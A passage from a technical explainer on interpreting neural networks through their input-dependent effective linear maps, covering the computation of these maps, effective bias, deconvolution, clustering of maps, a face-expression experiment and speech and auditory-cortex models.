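An ordinary forward pass through these layers takes 3.4 million multiplications, about as many as computing a single map. Forward multiplication is as efficient as backward multiplication only when computing every unit's map, because the second layer's maps can then be reused to compute the third's. Its advantage grows with depth. In a network with ten layers, all as wide as the input, collecting every unit's map takes about five times as many multiplications backward as forward.

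Lee and colleagues needed the gradient of every hidden unit at every training step, and they computed these gradients without back-propagation. With the gates fixed at their states for x, the network is affine, so subtracting its response to an all-zero input from its response to an input with a single 1 in position i gives the i-th weight of every unit. This takes about d + 1 forward passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. They found this about 12 times faster than back-propagation. For colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have about 270,000 components, they used a random subset of the components to keep training practical. For one unit and inputs of that size, a single backward pass takes far less computation.

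Memory is usually the tighter limit. At four bytes per number, forward multiplication holds a matrix of about 9 megabytes for each face image. A backward pass needs only the gates and one row at a time, and it can handle many images together. Summing one unit's pre-activations over a batch and differentiating the sum gives each image its own map, because no image affects another's response. Storing one unit's maps for 4,000 images takes about 37 megabytes, but storing them for all 1,000 second-layer units would take 37 gigabytes. The 2,000 gates below the third layer take only 250 bytes per image, or 1 megabyte for 4,000 images, and they are enough to recompute any third-layer unit's map.

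### Choices that change the collection

The gradient of a unit's output equals u(x) when the unit is on and zero when it is off. In the worked example, the unit is off at (1, 2), where its pre-activation has the map (−1, −1) but its output has the map (0, 0). At (0, 0.5) the unit is on, and both maps are (0, 0). Differentiating the pre-activation distinguishes these two cases, which look the same if only the output's maps are collected. The sign of z(x) still shows which rows to set to zero if the output's maps are needed later.

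In the face experiment, Montúfar and colleagues kept only the maps at inputs where the unit's activation was positive. These are the only inputs for which the unit passes anything to the next layer. However, a unit that is on for 5% of 4,000 inputs then contributes only 200 maps. The selection also favours inputs that match their maps, since the unit is on only when u(x)·x exceeds −c(x). In the worked example, the map (−1, −1) applies to a whole quarter of the plane, but the unit is on only in the strip of that quarter where x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 1.5. A sample of active inputs could easily miss this map, which shows that brightening either pixel tends to switch the unit off in that quarter.

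**Training or held-out inputs.** The maps are equally exact for training and held-out inputs, but some may occur more often in one set than in the other. Training inputs show how the unit responds to the examples it was trained on, while held-out inputs better indicate how it will respond to new ones. Montúfar and colleagues suggest using training samples, and Zeiler and Fergus visualised activations on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Collecting maps on both sets takes little extra work and shows whether the choice matters for a given network.

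Artificial inputs are a third option. For networks with two inputs, Sattelberg and colleagues used an even grid of 101 × 101 points. Grids are impractical for images, since even two brightness levels per pixel would give 2²³⁰⁴ images of 48 × 48 pixels. Random images are easy to generate, but they may fall in regions that no real data reaches. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that such regions exist but may have no bearing on the data the network handles.

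**Position in a convolutional layer.** A convolutional filter has a separate map at each position in the image, so a layer with 13 × 13 positions yields 169 maps per filter from one image. These maps come from overlapping patches, so they are not independent samples. Differentiating the filter's average response would blend the 169 shifted maps into one blurred picture.

Comparing maps from different positions requires cropping each map to the part of the image that can affect its unit, then lining up the crops. After two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions, this part is only 5 × 5 pixels. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, at most 75 of a unit's 150,528 weights can be nonzero, so the cropped maps also take much less space to store. Units near the edge of the image need separate treatment because padding replaces some of their inputs.

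Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each filter across the validation set. This is a sensible way to find what activates a filter most strongly, but it shows little about the maps behind the filter's weaker responses.

### What goes wrong without the effective bias

Leaving out the effective bias c(x) can make a unit look off when it is on. At (2, 1) in the worked example, the weighted sum is −1, but adding the effective bias of 1.5 gives a response of 0.5.

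The bias also makes the response depend on contrast. Doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) leaves the gates and the map unchanged, but the weighted sum falls to −2 and the response to −0.5, so the unit switches off.

Every term of c(x) contains a bias, so if all of a network's biases are zero, every unit has an effective bias of zero for every input. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, built such networks to remove noise from photographs. They first measured the effective bias of the outputs, which they call the net bias, in ordinary networks. It stayed small at the noise levels used in training. In networks trained on only part of the noise range, it rose sharply at higher levels, and the denoising became much worse.

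This also shows that the choice of inputs matters. Someone who collected maps only at familiar noise levels would have found the bias negligible and missed what happened outside that range.

Mohan and colleagues then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, and retrained the networks. They trained both versions of one network on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and tested them at 90. The ordinary version did badly, while the bias-free version matched the best methods of the time.

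In a denoising network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every response by the same number and changes no gates. Each pixel of the cleaned image is exactly a weighted sum of the noisy image's pixels, and its effective map gives the weights. When drawn as images, these maps were local averages whose weights sum to one. They avoided blurring across edges and spread over a wider area as the noise increased.

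Later work on denoising used the same property. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence driven mask design for self-supervised seismic denoising* (2023) uses a bias-free network so that each cleaned pixel of a seismic image is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) analyses the full matrix of such weights for a denoiser that also classifies images, and finds that the patterns the denoiser amplifies most are large-scale features of the original image.

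All of these maps belong to output pixels, but the argument also holds for hidden units. It doesn't help with a network that already has biases, because deleting the biases after training would switch gates and change what the network computes. For such a network, c(x) has to be stored.

### How deconvolution differs

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method also works backward from a unit to the pixels, and its pictures can look like effective maps. It keeps the unit's activation and sets all the others in the layer to zero. Working down through the layers, it repeatedly undoes max-pooling by returning each value to the position where the maximum occurred, rectifies the signal, and applies the layer's filters in reverse.

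The two methods differ in the second operation. A gradient passes through a rectifier if the unit was on during the forward pass, while a deconvolution signal passes if the signal itself is positive on the backward pass, regardless of whether the unit was on during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus chose this rule because the network's features are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

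In the worked example, the second-layer unit has weights (2, −1) on the two first-layer units. At (2, 1) both first-layer units are on, so the gradient uses both weights and gives the map (1, −3). Deconvolution drops the negative weight and gives 2·(1, −1) = (2, −2), multiplied by the unit's activation. Deconvolution gives this same pattern for every input that activates the unit, including (0, 0.5), where the true map is (0, 0). The two methods agree only where the first unit is on and the second is off.

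Without pooling, deconvolution produces just one pattern per unit. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the pictures vary from image to image because the positions of the pooling maxima vary, not because of the rectifiers' gates. According to Montúfar and colleagues, deconvolution and their own method have different purposes. Deconvolution approximately inverts the network's computation, whereas their method finds the linear maps the unit actually applies, which requires no approximate inverse.

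The approximation still had some practical success. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square and found that a filter's activity fell sharply when the square hid the structure shown in the filter's picture. The pictures can therefore locate what drives a strong response, although they can't be used to reconstruct the response or to count a unit's maps.

### Smooth activations and language models

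Most current language models don't use plain rectifiers. One common replacement is Swish, which multiplies the pre-activation z by sigmoid(z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. This factor acts as a gate that can be partly open so, unlike with a rectifier, one must choose whether to take the gradient or to freeze the gate at its current value and treat the rest as linear.

At z = 1 the gate is 0.73, so the output and the frozen slope are both 0.73. The gradient is higher, at 0.93, because a small increase in z also opens the gate further. At z = −2 the frozen slope is 0.12 and the gradient is −0.09, so they differ in sign. Multiplying the frozen slope by z gives the output, and the gradient gives the approximate effect of a small change in z. For a rectifier, the frozen slope and the gradient are equal.

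Freezing also requires choosing which factor to freeze. The product x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives the map (0, 2), and freezing x₂ gives (3, 0). Both maps reproduce the 6, but the first assigns all of it to x₂ and the second assigns all of it to x₁, so exact reconstruction doesn't single out one correct map. The gradient, (3, 2), gives 12 when applied to the same input.

Language models contain many such products. In an attention layer, each position in the text receives a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and both the weights and the vectors depend on the input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes the attention weights, the gates of the activation functions and the scale factors of the normalisation layers at their values for one text, so the gradient flows only through the remaining linear parts. In models without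 additive biases, this gives one matrix for each token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying each token's input vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output vector.

Golden tested this on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. With double-precision arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit set by rounding. The ordinary gradient gave results far from the output. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), includes a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision.

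The tiny error confirms that the method works as intended, but it doesn't measure how linear these models are. The algebra guarantees the reconstruction once every nonlinear factor is frozen. The frozen map also omits part of an input's effect, since changing a word can change the attention weights as well as the values they multiply.

Golden mainly studies the output vector. Each row of the matrices is the frozen map of one component of that vector, and Golden interprets these components as units of the last layer. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the rows with the largest weights correspond to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin". Golden also computes matrices for the outputs of intermediate layers and of their attention and feedforward blocks, but not for the hidden units within the feedforward blocks. One could also apply the method to a hidden unit by stopping the calculation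 at its pre-activation.

Computing the full set of matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. At that rate, 4,000 texts would take about 11 hours. A single unit needs only one row of each matrix, so it requires only one backward pass per text. Golden applied the method to 100 short phrases, but to compare the overall structure of two models' matrices rather than to collect one unit's maps across many texts.

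It would also run into a difficulty that rectifier networks don't have, because there are no regions over which the map stays constant. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear because a frozen map is exact only for the input that produced it, and the map can be very different a short distance away. Two different texts will therefore almost never share a map exactly, so any grouping has to rely on similarity.

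## Grouping the collected maps, with the 2014 face experiment

A collection of maps usually has almost as many different rows as inputs. Sattelberg and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that fewer than 1% of the images shared a map with another image, even in simple networks. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* reports 7,423 gate patterns, each with its own linear model, among about 7,900 training examples for a network trained on credit records. Both figures are for network outputs. A hidden unit has fewer gates before it and may repeat its maps more often, but a third-layer unit in the face network still has 2,000 of them. Nobody can study thousands of pictures for each unit, and many may be nearly identical, so the usual solution is to sort the maps into a few groups and look at one picture from each.

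### k-means on four maps

Montúfar and colleagues sorted their maps with k-means, a common clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres, often data points picked at random. It assigns each map to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its maps, and repeats both steps until no map changes cluster. The distance is Euclidean, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights.

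The second-layer unit of the worked example has the maps (1, −3), (2, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are (1, −3) and (0, 0). The map (2, −2) joins the first centre, which is 1.41 away, because the second is 2.83 away. The map (−1, −1) joins the second centre, which is 1.41 away, because the first is 2.83 away. The centres then move to the averages of their clusters, (1.5, −2.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). On the next pass no map changes cluster, so the algorithm stops.

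K-means can give a different answer when it starts from different centres. Starting from (1, −3) and (2, −2), it groups (1, −3) with (−1, −1) and (2, −2) with (0, 0), then stops. The squared distances from the maps to their centres total 8 in this solution, compared with 2 in the first. The standard precaution is to run k-means from many starts and keep the solution with the lowest total.

Each solution divides the maps by whether one of the earlier units is on or off. The better solution divides them by the first unit, and the worse one by the second. The map jumps by (2, −2) at the first unit's gate, a length of 2.83, and by (−1, −1) at the second's, a length of 1.41. In this example, the better k-means solution divides the maps at the gate with the larger jump. In a large network, where many gates switch together, the clusters tend to reflect the combinations of gates that change the map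 most.

Every input contributes one row, so common maps have more influence on the cluster centres. If 90 inputs had the map (1, −3) and 10 had (2, −2), the centre of their cluster would be (1.1, −2.9). The clusters also depend on whether the rows include the effective bias, as those of Sattelberg and colleagues do. Pieces with the same template but different thresholds fall into one cluster if the bias is left out. When it is included, a large bias can outweigh small differences between the templates.

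### Strength and direction

Euclidean distance separates maps that have the same pattern but different strengths. With leaky rectifiers in the worked example, the map (1, −3) is 2.85 from its weak copy, (0.1, −0.3). The map (−0.8, −1.2), which applies when only the second pre-activation is positive, is 1.27 from the weak copy. Euclidean k-means would therefore tend to group the weak map with a different template rather than with its stronger copy.

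Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two maps, does not depend on their strength. It is 0 between (0.1, −0.3) and (1, −3), and 0.39 between (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.8, −1.2). Correlation distance subtracts each map's average weight first, so adding a constant to all of a map's weights doesn't change the distance either. Scaling every map to length 1 before running k-means is an easy way to cluster by direction, because the squared Euclidean distance between two maps of length 1 is twice their cosine distance.

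Scaling the maps has two drawbacks. A map of all zeros has no direction, so it needs its own group, and a very weak map gets as much influence as a strong one. A map ten times as strong also makes the unit's response ten times as sensitive to the same change, so the range of strengths within each cluster is worth recording. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* similarly treats changes in a map's gain and changes in its shape as different kinds of nonlinearity.

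*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* shows why the choice of similarity measure matters. In a network trained on house prices, several of the linear models point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in scale. The paper's merging procedure can still keep them separate because it uses Euclidean distance between the weights and biases.

### Averages that the unit never applies

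The first cluster in the worked example has its centre at (1.5, −2.5), a map the unit doesn't apply to any input. Averaging the biases as well gives 1, and the resulting formula predicts 1.5 at (2, 1) and 3.5 at (0, −1), where the true pre-activations are 0.5 and 2.5. With images, averaging can also blur edges that lie in slightly different places, or produce a clean-looking template from individually noisy maps.

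The remedy is to show the real map nearest to each centre, with the input it came from. Here (1, −3) and (2, −2) are equally near, so either will do. Placing a few other maps from the cluster beside it shows how much the cluster varies.

Sattelberg and colleagues measured how much averaging the maps affects classification. For each of the ten outputs of four MNIST networks, they clustered the maps from the 60,000 training images. Then, for each test image, they replaced each output's real map with the nearest cluster centre. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly.

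| Clusters per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9,603 | 9,807 | 9,908 | 9,892 |
| 1 | 8,679 | 6,766 | 974 | 1,432 |
| 10 | 9,231 | 8,639 | 9,660 | 8,166 |
| 100 | 9,434 | 9,382 | 9,689 | 8,458 |
| 1,000 | 9,508 | 9,586 | 9,695 | 8,982 |
| 10,000 | 9,554 | 9,696 | 9,752 | 9,381 |

Inception-v3 is at chance level with one average map per output and at 96.6% with ten. Ten average maps per output cannot replace the network on their own, because the procedure still needs the full network to compute each test image's real map and so choose the centre. That choice carries much of the information, since ten clusters for each of ten outputs give ten billion possible combinations of centres. Sattelberg and colleagues present the clustering as a tool for analysis and have no method for building a simpler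 network from it.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The total squared distance can't determine k, because the lowest achievable total never rises as k grows. For the four maps above, it is 10 with one cluster, 2 with two, 1 with three and 0 with four. A common rule of thumb is to stop at the "elbow", where the improvement slows. Here that gives two clusters, which is a reasonable summary of how the maps are spread out, although the unit has exactly four maps.

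The gap statistic makes the rule more precise. The gap is how far the logarithm of the total falls below its average for artificial data without clusters, usually points scattered evenly over the same range. A larger gap indicates a better k, and the usual rule takes the smallest k whose gap is within one standard error of the gap for k + 1. For maps of images, the artificial data must be chosen carefully because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights. Almost any real collection would look clustered beside points scattered independently in every pixel.

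Another approach is to look for a k that gives similar clusters on different samples. Von Luxburg (2010) reviews this popular method in *Clustering stability*, and *Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* (2019) describes several versions. In one, called prediction strength, the user splits the data in two and clusters each half. The user then groups the second half using the centres from the first, and the score measures how well this grouping agrees with the second half's own clusters. For a convolutional layer, all maps from one image should go in the same half.

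Stable clusters need not be distinct groups. Suppose a unit's maps fill an elongated cloud evenly. Clustering large samples of them with k = 2 will nearly always split the cloud across the middle, so the clusters are stable even though there is no gap between them.

A third option is to choose k by how well the clusters serve a purpose. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* merges similar linear models from neighbouring regions, fits a new model to the training examples in each merged group, and tries values of k from 1 to 20. Over 100 runs on the credit records, this method produced an average of 1.55 clusters. The fitted models scored 0.805 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.800 for the original network, so the network's thousands of linear models added no predictive accuracy. But because the final models are fitted to the data, they describe the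 prediction task better than the network.

Fixing k in advance takes less work, but it hides how varied the unit is. If k is four, a unit with two clearly different maps and a little noise produces four pictures, and so does a unit with forty different maps. Running several values of k and reporting the spread within each cluster would distinguish the two units. Comparisons between units or layers have the same problem, because a fixed k makes them all appear equally varied.

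### When the maps vary continuously

When thousands of earlier gates each make a small change, a unit's maps may form a continuous spread rather than separate groups. If the maps lay evenly along the line from (1, −3) to (2, −2), k-means would cut the line into k equal parts at arbitrary points, and describing the line itself would be more accurate.

Singular value decomposition does this. After subtracting the average map from every row of the matrix M of collected maps, it writes

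M = USVᵀ.

The rows of Vᵀ are mutually perpendicular patterns of length 1 that can be drawn as images. S gives the size of each pattern's contribution, and U gives each input's share. Every map is the average map plus a weighted sum of the patterns. With the average subtracted, this decomposition is the same as principal component analysis.

The four maps in the worked example average (0.5, −1.5). The first pattern points along (1, −1) and accounts for 80% of the squared variation, and the second points along (1, 1) and accounts for the other 20%. These are the directions of the two first-layer units' weights. The match is exact only because those weights are perpendicular and all four gate patterns count equally. In general, every effective map is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors, so the number of patterns can't exceed the number of first-layer units, which is 1,000 in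 the face network.

Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, used this method on networks that predict neural activity in the auditory cortex of ferrets. For most neurons in the primary auditory cortex, between 2 and 11 patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation in the maps. To check that the patterns were sufficient, they trained a new model that received only how closely the sound matched each pattern. It predicted the neurons' activity nearly as well as the full network did.

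Like cluster averages, the patterns may not match any map the unit applies. Because they must be perpendicular, a single pattern can also mix several templates. The patterns are most useful as axes for plotting the maps. Each map's position along the first two or three axes shows whether the maps form clumps, in which case clustering makes sense, or vary continuously.

### Grouping by gates

Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, put two inputs in the same cluster if exactly the same units are active for both, so they don't have to choose a distance or a value of k. Each cluster has a single map, so no averaging is needed. They apply this to the network's output, but for a hidden unit it is enough to compare which units are active in earlier layers.

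They tested it on a task with a known answer. Each of 100,000 examples had ten true-or-false features, and the correct output was "true" if v₁ and v₃ were both true, or if v₂ was true and v₃ false. The other seven features were noise. A network with hidden layers of four and two units, trained with a penalty that discouraged activity, learned the task perfectly. It used three gate patterns. In one, every unit was off and the prediction was "false". The second covered the cases where v₁ and v₃ were true, and its map gave v₂ a weight of zero. The third covered the cases where v₂ was true and v₃ false, and its map gave v₁ a weight of zero.

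Without the penalty, the network still solved the task but used eight patterns, one for each combination of the three relevant features. The number of clusters therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

A network of the same size, trained to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, was 77% accurate and also produced three clusters. One contained only first-class women, all of whom the network predicted would survive, and another contained only third-class men, all of whom it predicted would die. The third was mixed. Being older raised the predicted chance of survival in the first cluster and lowered it in the other two.

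Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that the number of clusters may become very large. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) point out in *REALM* that in bigger networks nearly every input can have its own gate pattern. They therefore train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate the deep one, cluster similar gate patterns in the imitation, and fit a new linear model to each cluster. They analyze a simplified case and find that more clusters can fit the function more closely, but each cluster has fewer examples, and a small disturbance is more likely to move an input into another cluster. The method is designed to explain predictions, and its clusters describe the imitation rather than any hidden unit of the original network.

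Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, cluster the original network's gate patterns by the number of gates that differ. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, one cluster in the earlier layers grouped "http" with "https", and one in the later layers contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. They argue that similar gate patterns give similar maps on average, provided that no weights are unusually large. But the number of differing gates can be a poor guide to how much a particular unit's map changes, because it counts every gate equally. In the worked example, switching one gate moves the map twice as far as switching the other, and switching a gate with zero gain doesn't move it at all.

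Clustering the units' activations can sometimes recover the gates. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies k-means to hidden activations sampled at several stages of training, with k set to 2, 3 and 4. With k set to 4, the clusters exactly match the gating pattern used in the paper's theoretical analysis.

### Grouping the inputs that activate a unit

A different method starts from the inputs. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) wanted to show the different kinds of image that activate the same unit. For each hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most strongly. They described each image by the activations of the unit's whole layer, compressed these descriptions to two dimensions, and grouped them with k-means, setting k to 10 by hand in their main procedure. They then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre and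 searched from that average for an image that strongly activates the unit.

Erhan and colleagues had found that searches from random starts mostly led to the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues started from the averages and obtained clearly different pictures. For an output unit that recognises bell peppers, these pictures included a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The pictures for units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, but they differed more and more from the third layer onward. The published examples are hand-picked, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many kinds of image a unit responds to.

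Clustering the inputs can produce different groups from clustering their maps. A first-layer unit with weights (1, 0) responds equally to (3, 5) and (3, −5). These inputs are far apart and could fall into different clusters, but the unit has only one map. The folded unit with pre-activation 2|x₁| + |x₂| − 3 gives 1.2 at both (0.1, 4) and (−0.1, 4), which are almost identical inputs, but its maps there are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Clustering the inputs shows what kinds of image activate the unit, and clustering the maps shows how its response would change if those images changed.

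### The face experiment

Montúfar and colleagues trained their network on the Toronto Faces Dataset, a set of face photographs, each labelled with one of seven expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The network had three hidden layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 rectifiers. To get cleaner and sharper pictures, they penalised large weights, rescaled the weights to a fixed length after every training step, and used dropout in the first two layers. The network misclassified 20.49% of the faces, which they considered reasonable for a network without convolutions.

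For the first layer, they plotted the weights of 16 randomly chosen units. They also chose 20 random units from each of the second and third layers. They collected each unit's maps on the training images, kept those where its activation was positive, and sorted them into four clusters with k-means. They then displayed the four units in each layer whose maps were furthest apart in Euclidean distance, with one representative map from each cluster. They don't specify whether the representative is the cluster's average or a real map. They plotted each map twice, once at its actual strength and once scaled to show only its direction. For the output layer, they showed all seven units.

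Two more sets of pictures show single units in the third layer. For one of the four displayed units, Montúfar and colleagues drew the differences between its representative maps. They took these differences to show what kind of invariance the unit had learned. From all the pictures, they concluded that units in higher layers become invariant to more abstract changes in the image.

For another third-layer unit, chosen at random, they constructed three images that all give an activation of exactly 2.5. They began with three training images whose activations were close to 2.5 and moved each one along its own effective map until the activation was exact. If no gate switches on the way, the required step is

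(2.5 − z(x))·u(x)/‖u(x)‖²,

where ‖u(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Beneath each constructed image they drew its map. They judged that the unit responds to a wide-open mouth and open eyes, and is invariant to other features such as the eyebrows.

### Testing the conclusion about invariance

The pictures are evidence that some units in the second and third layers apply visibly different maps to different faces. They don't show how common this is, because the displayed units are the most varied fifth of those sampled. Euclidean distance also favours units with strong maps, although the pictures scaled to show direction help to reveal any units whose maps differ mainly in strength. Comparing the layers would require measuring all 20 units in each, for example by the average cosine distance between each unit's maps, and preferably doing the same for an untrained network.

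Choosing four clusters creates a similar problem for the difference images, because k-means divides any varied collection into parts with different averages. For example, if a single bell-shaped distribution is cut in half, the averages of the halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. The four representatives were therefore bound to differ, and only the size and pattern of their differences could be informative.

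An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, show that testing for differences between clusters found by k-means produces too many false positives, and they derive a test that corrects for the clustering. According to Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, using separate data for the test isn't enough either, because the new data still have to be sorted into clusters by the same measurements that the test then compares. Four clusters make six pairs to compare. Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, extend the corrected test to several pairs at once, including some cases where the data influence which pairs are tested.

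Even a genuine difference between two maps need not be an invariance, because it only shows where the unit's sensitivity changes. For the folded unit, subtracting (−2, 1) from (2, 1) gives (4, 0), which correctly points to the first pixel, whose sign doesn't affect the response. In the worked example, subtracting (2, −2) from (1, −3) gives (−1, −1), but the unit doesn't ignore that change everywhere. Brightening both pixels by the same amount has no effect under (2, −2) but lowers the response under (1, −3).

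The three images all produce an activation of 2.5, but a first-layer unit could also respond equally to three different images, even though it applies the same template to each. If the images have 2,304 pixels, a first-layer unit gives exactly 2.5 everywhere on a flat surface with 2,303 dimensions, which contains infinitely many different-looking images. The maps drawn beneath the three images are therefore better evidence of different templates than the equal activations are.

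Equal activations also don't show that the eyebrows are irrelevant. In the worked example, x₂ affects the response, but the responses at (2, 1) and (0, 0.5) are equal only because the differences in x₁ and x₂ offset each other. Eyebrows could similarly affect the face unit, with their effect canceled by a difference elsewhere in the image. A direct test would change only the eyebrows in many photographs, measure how the unit's response changes, and compare this with the effect of equally large changes to the mouth and eyes.

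## What the maps showed in speech networks and models of auditory cortex

Research on speech went further than the face experiment, which left open how much a typical unit's maps vary. In *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017) studied feed-forward networks trained to match acoustic data to phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. For each data point, they expressed the exact function the network applied as a linear transform. They found that the networks selectively warp the space of acoustic features and form "prototypical functions" to account for the possible variation within each class.

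In a talk on the same work, *Feature Representation and Transformation in Multilayer Perceptron Acoustic Models*, Nagamine (2017) describes the warping as progressively nonlinear, with most emphasis on the dimensions that best discriminate between inputs. For example, the same vowel sounds different when different people say it, and a network could recognise all the versions by switching between templates instead of using one compromise template.

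The finding about prototypes applies to phoneme classes, which correspond to a classifier's outputs. A hidden unit usually contributes to many classes, so it doesn't necessarily have a separate prototype for each one.

### Networks fitted to recordings from the brain

Mesgarani's group later used the same kind of map to study the brain. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) worked with five epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients listened to 30 minutes of stories read by four speakers. The researchers analyzed the 97 electrode sites that responded to speech, with 50 in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 in the superior temporal gyrus, most of which handles later stages of processing.

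Keshishian and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the activity at each site. Each network's input was a spectrogram of the last 400 milliseconds of sound, with 32 frequency bands at 40 time steps, or 1,280 numbers. Three convolutional layers extracted features, two more combined them, and a layer of 32 units fed a single output unit. All the hidden units were rectifiers. Each network had about 37,000 gates, counting every position in the convolutional layers.

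The maps in this study belong to the output unit, which represents a site in the brain. Like a hidden unit, it takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the same formula gives its effective map. But the output unit is trained to reproduce a particular recording, while hidden units have no specified target. The amount of variation in these maps is therefore only a rough guide to how much the maps of a classifier's hidden units might vary.

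Neuroscientists often describe an auditory neuron by its spectrotemporal receptive field, which gives one weight to each combination of frequency and delay. A positive weight at 1,000 hertz and 50 milliseconds means that energy at that frequency raises the response 50 milliseconds later. In the standard linear model, these weights are the same for every sound. The output unit's effective map has the same layout, so one can read it as a receptive field that applies to the last 400 milliseconds of sound. Keshishian and colleagues call it a dynamic spectrotemporal receptive field, or DSTRF. They computed it every 10 milliseconds over 40 seconds of held-out speech, which gives about 4,000 maps per site.

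Only the output unit had a bias, so the effective bias was the same for every input. As in the bias-free denoising networks, the map could change with the pattern of the sound within the window but not with its overall scale.

The networks predicted the held-out responses better than the linear model at 87 of the 97 sites. After correction for noise in the recordings, the share of variance they explained was higher by an average of 0.07 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus. Variation among the maps would be of little interest if a single fixed map predicted the brain's activity equally well.

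### Measuring the diversity of a site's maps

Keshishian and colleagues put each site's maps into a matrix and calculated its singular values, which give the sizes of the patterns that make up the maps. They defined complexity as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one. If every map is a multiple of one template, only one singular value is above zero and the complexity is 1. The four maps in the worked example, (1, −3), (2, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), have singular values of 4.15 and 1.67, so their complexity is 1.40. The maximum complexity is 2 for two inputs and 1,280 for 1,280 inputs.

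The average complexity was 41.0 in Heschl's gyrus and 59.7 in the superior temporal gyrus. Many very small singular values can add up to a large total, so these figures don't mean that a typical site had 41 or 60 templates. For example, if the largest singular value is 1 and the other 1,279 are all 0.01, the complexity is 13.8, even though the first pattern accounts for 89% of the sum of the squared weights. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing sites than to counting the templates at one site.

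Complexity also depends on how much the maps have in common. The definition doesn't subtract the average map first, so a strong shared template raises the largest singular value and lowers the complexity. Two sites whose maps vary equally across inputs could therefore have different complexities because one has a stronger average map.

A second measure supported the same conclusion. On average, more gates switched from one 10-millisecond step to the next in the networks for the superior temporal gyrus than in those for Heschl's gyrus. This would be weak evidence on its own, because a gate can switch without changing the output unit's map.

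The best evidence that the diversity is meaningful is its link with prediction. The network tended to improve more on the linear model's predictions at sites with higher complexity, with a correlation of 0.66. Fitting noise could also produce varied maps, but it should not improve predictions of new speech.

### Changes in strength, timing and shape

Keshishian and colleagues looked through the maps over time and saw three kinds of variation, which they then measured separately.

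**Gain change** is variation in the strength of the map while its pattern stays the same. They measured the map's strength at each moment as the standard deviation of its 1,280 weights, then calculated how much this strength varied over the test speech. They suggest that gain change may reflect adaptation, in which neurons adjust their sensitivity to recent sound. In support of this, sites with more gain change benefited more from a simpler model that included short-term plasticity, the tendency of connections between neurons to weaken with use and then recover. The correlation was modest, at 0.24. Since the networks' maps don't depend on the overall scale of the input, any adaptation the maps capture must come from contrasts within the 400-millisecond window.

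**Temporal hold** occurs when the map keeps its pattern but the pattern moves to longer delays as time passes. A small network shows how rectifiers can produce it. Let x₁ be the newest of four sound levels and x₄ the oldest, and take a unit with the pre-activation

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + max(0, x₃ − x₄).

Suppose the levels over six steps are 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and 3, so that a sudden sound begins at the fourth step and then fades.

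| Step | Levels, newest first | Effective map | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (5, 1, 2, 3) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 5 | (4, 5, 1, 2) | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 4 |
| 6 | (3, 4, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 4 |

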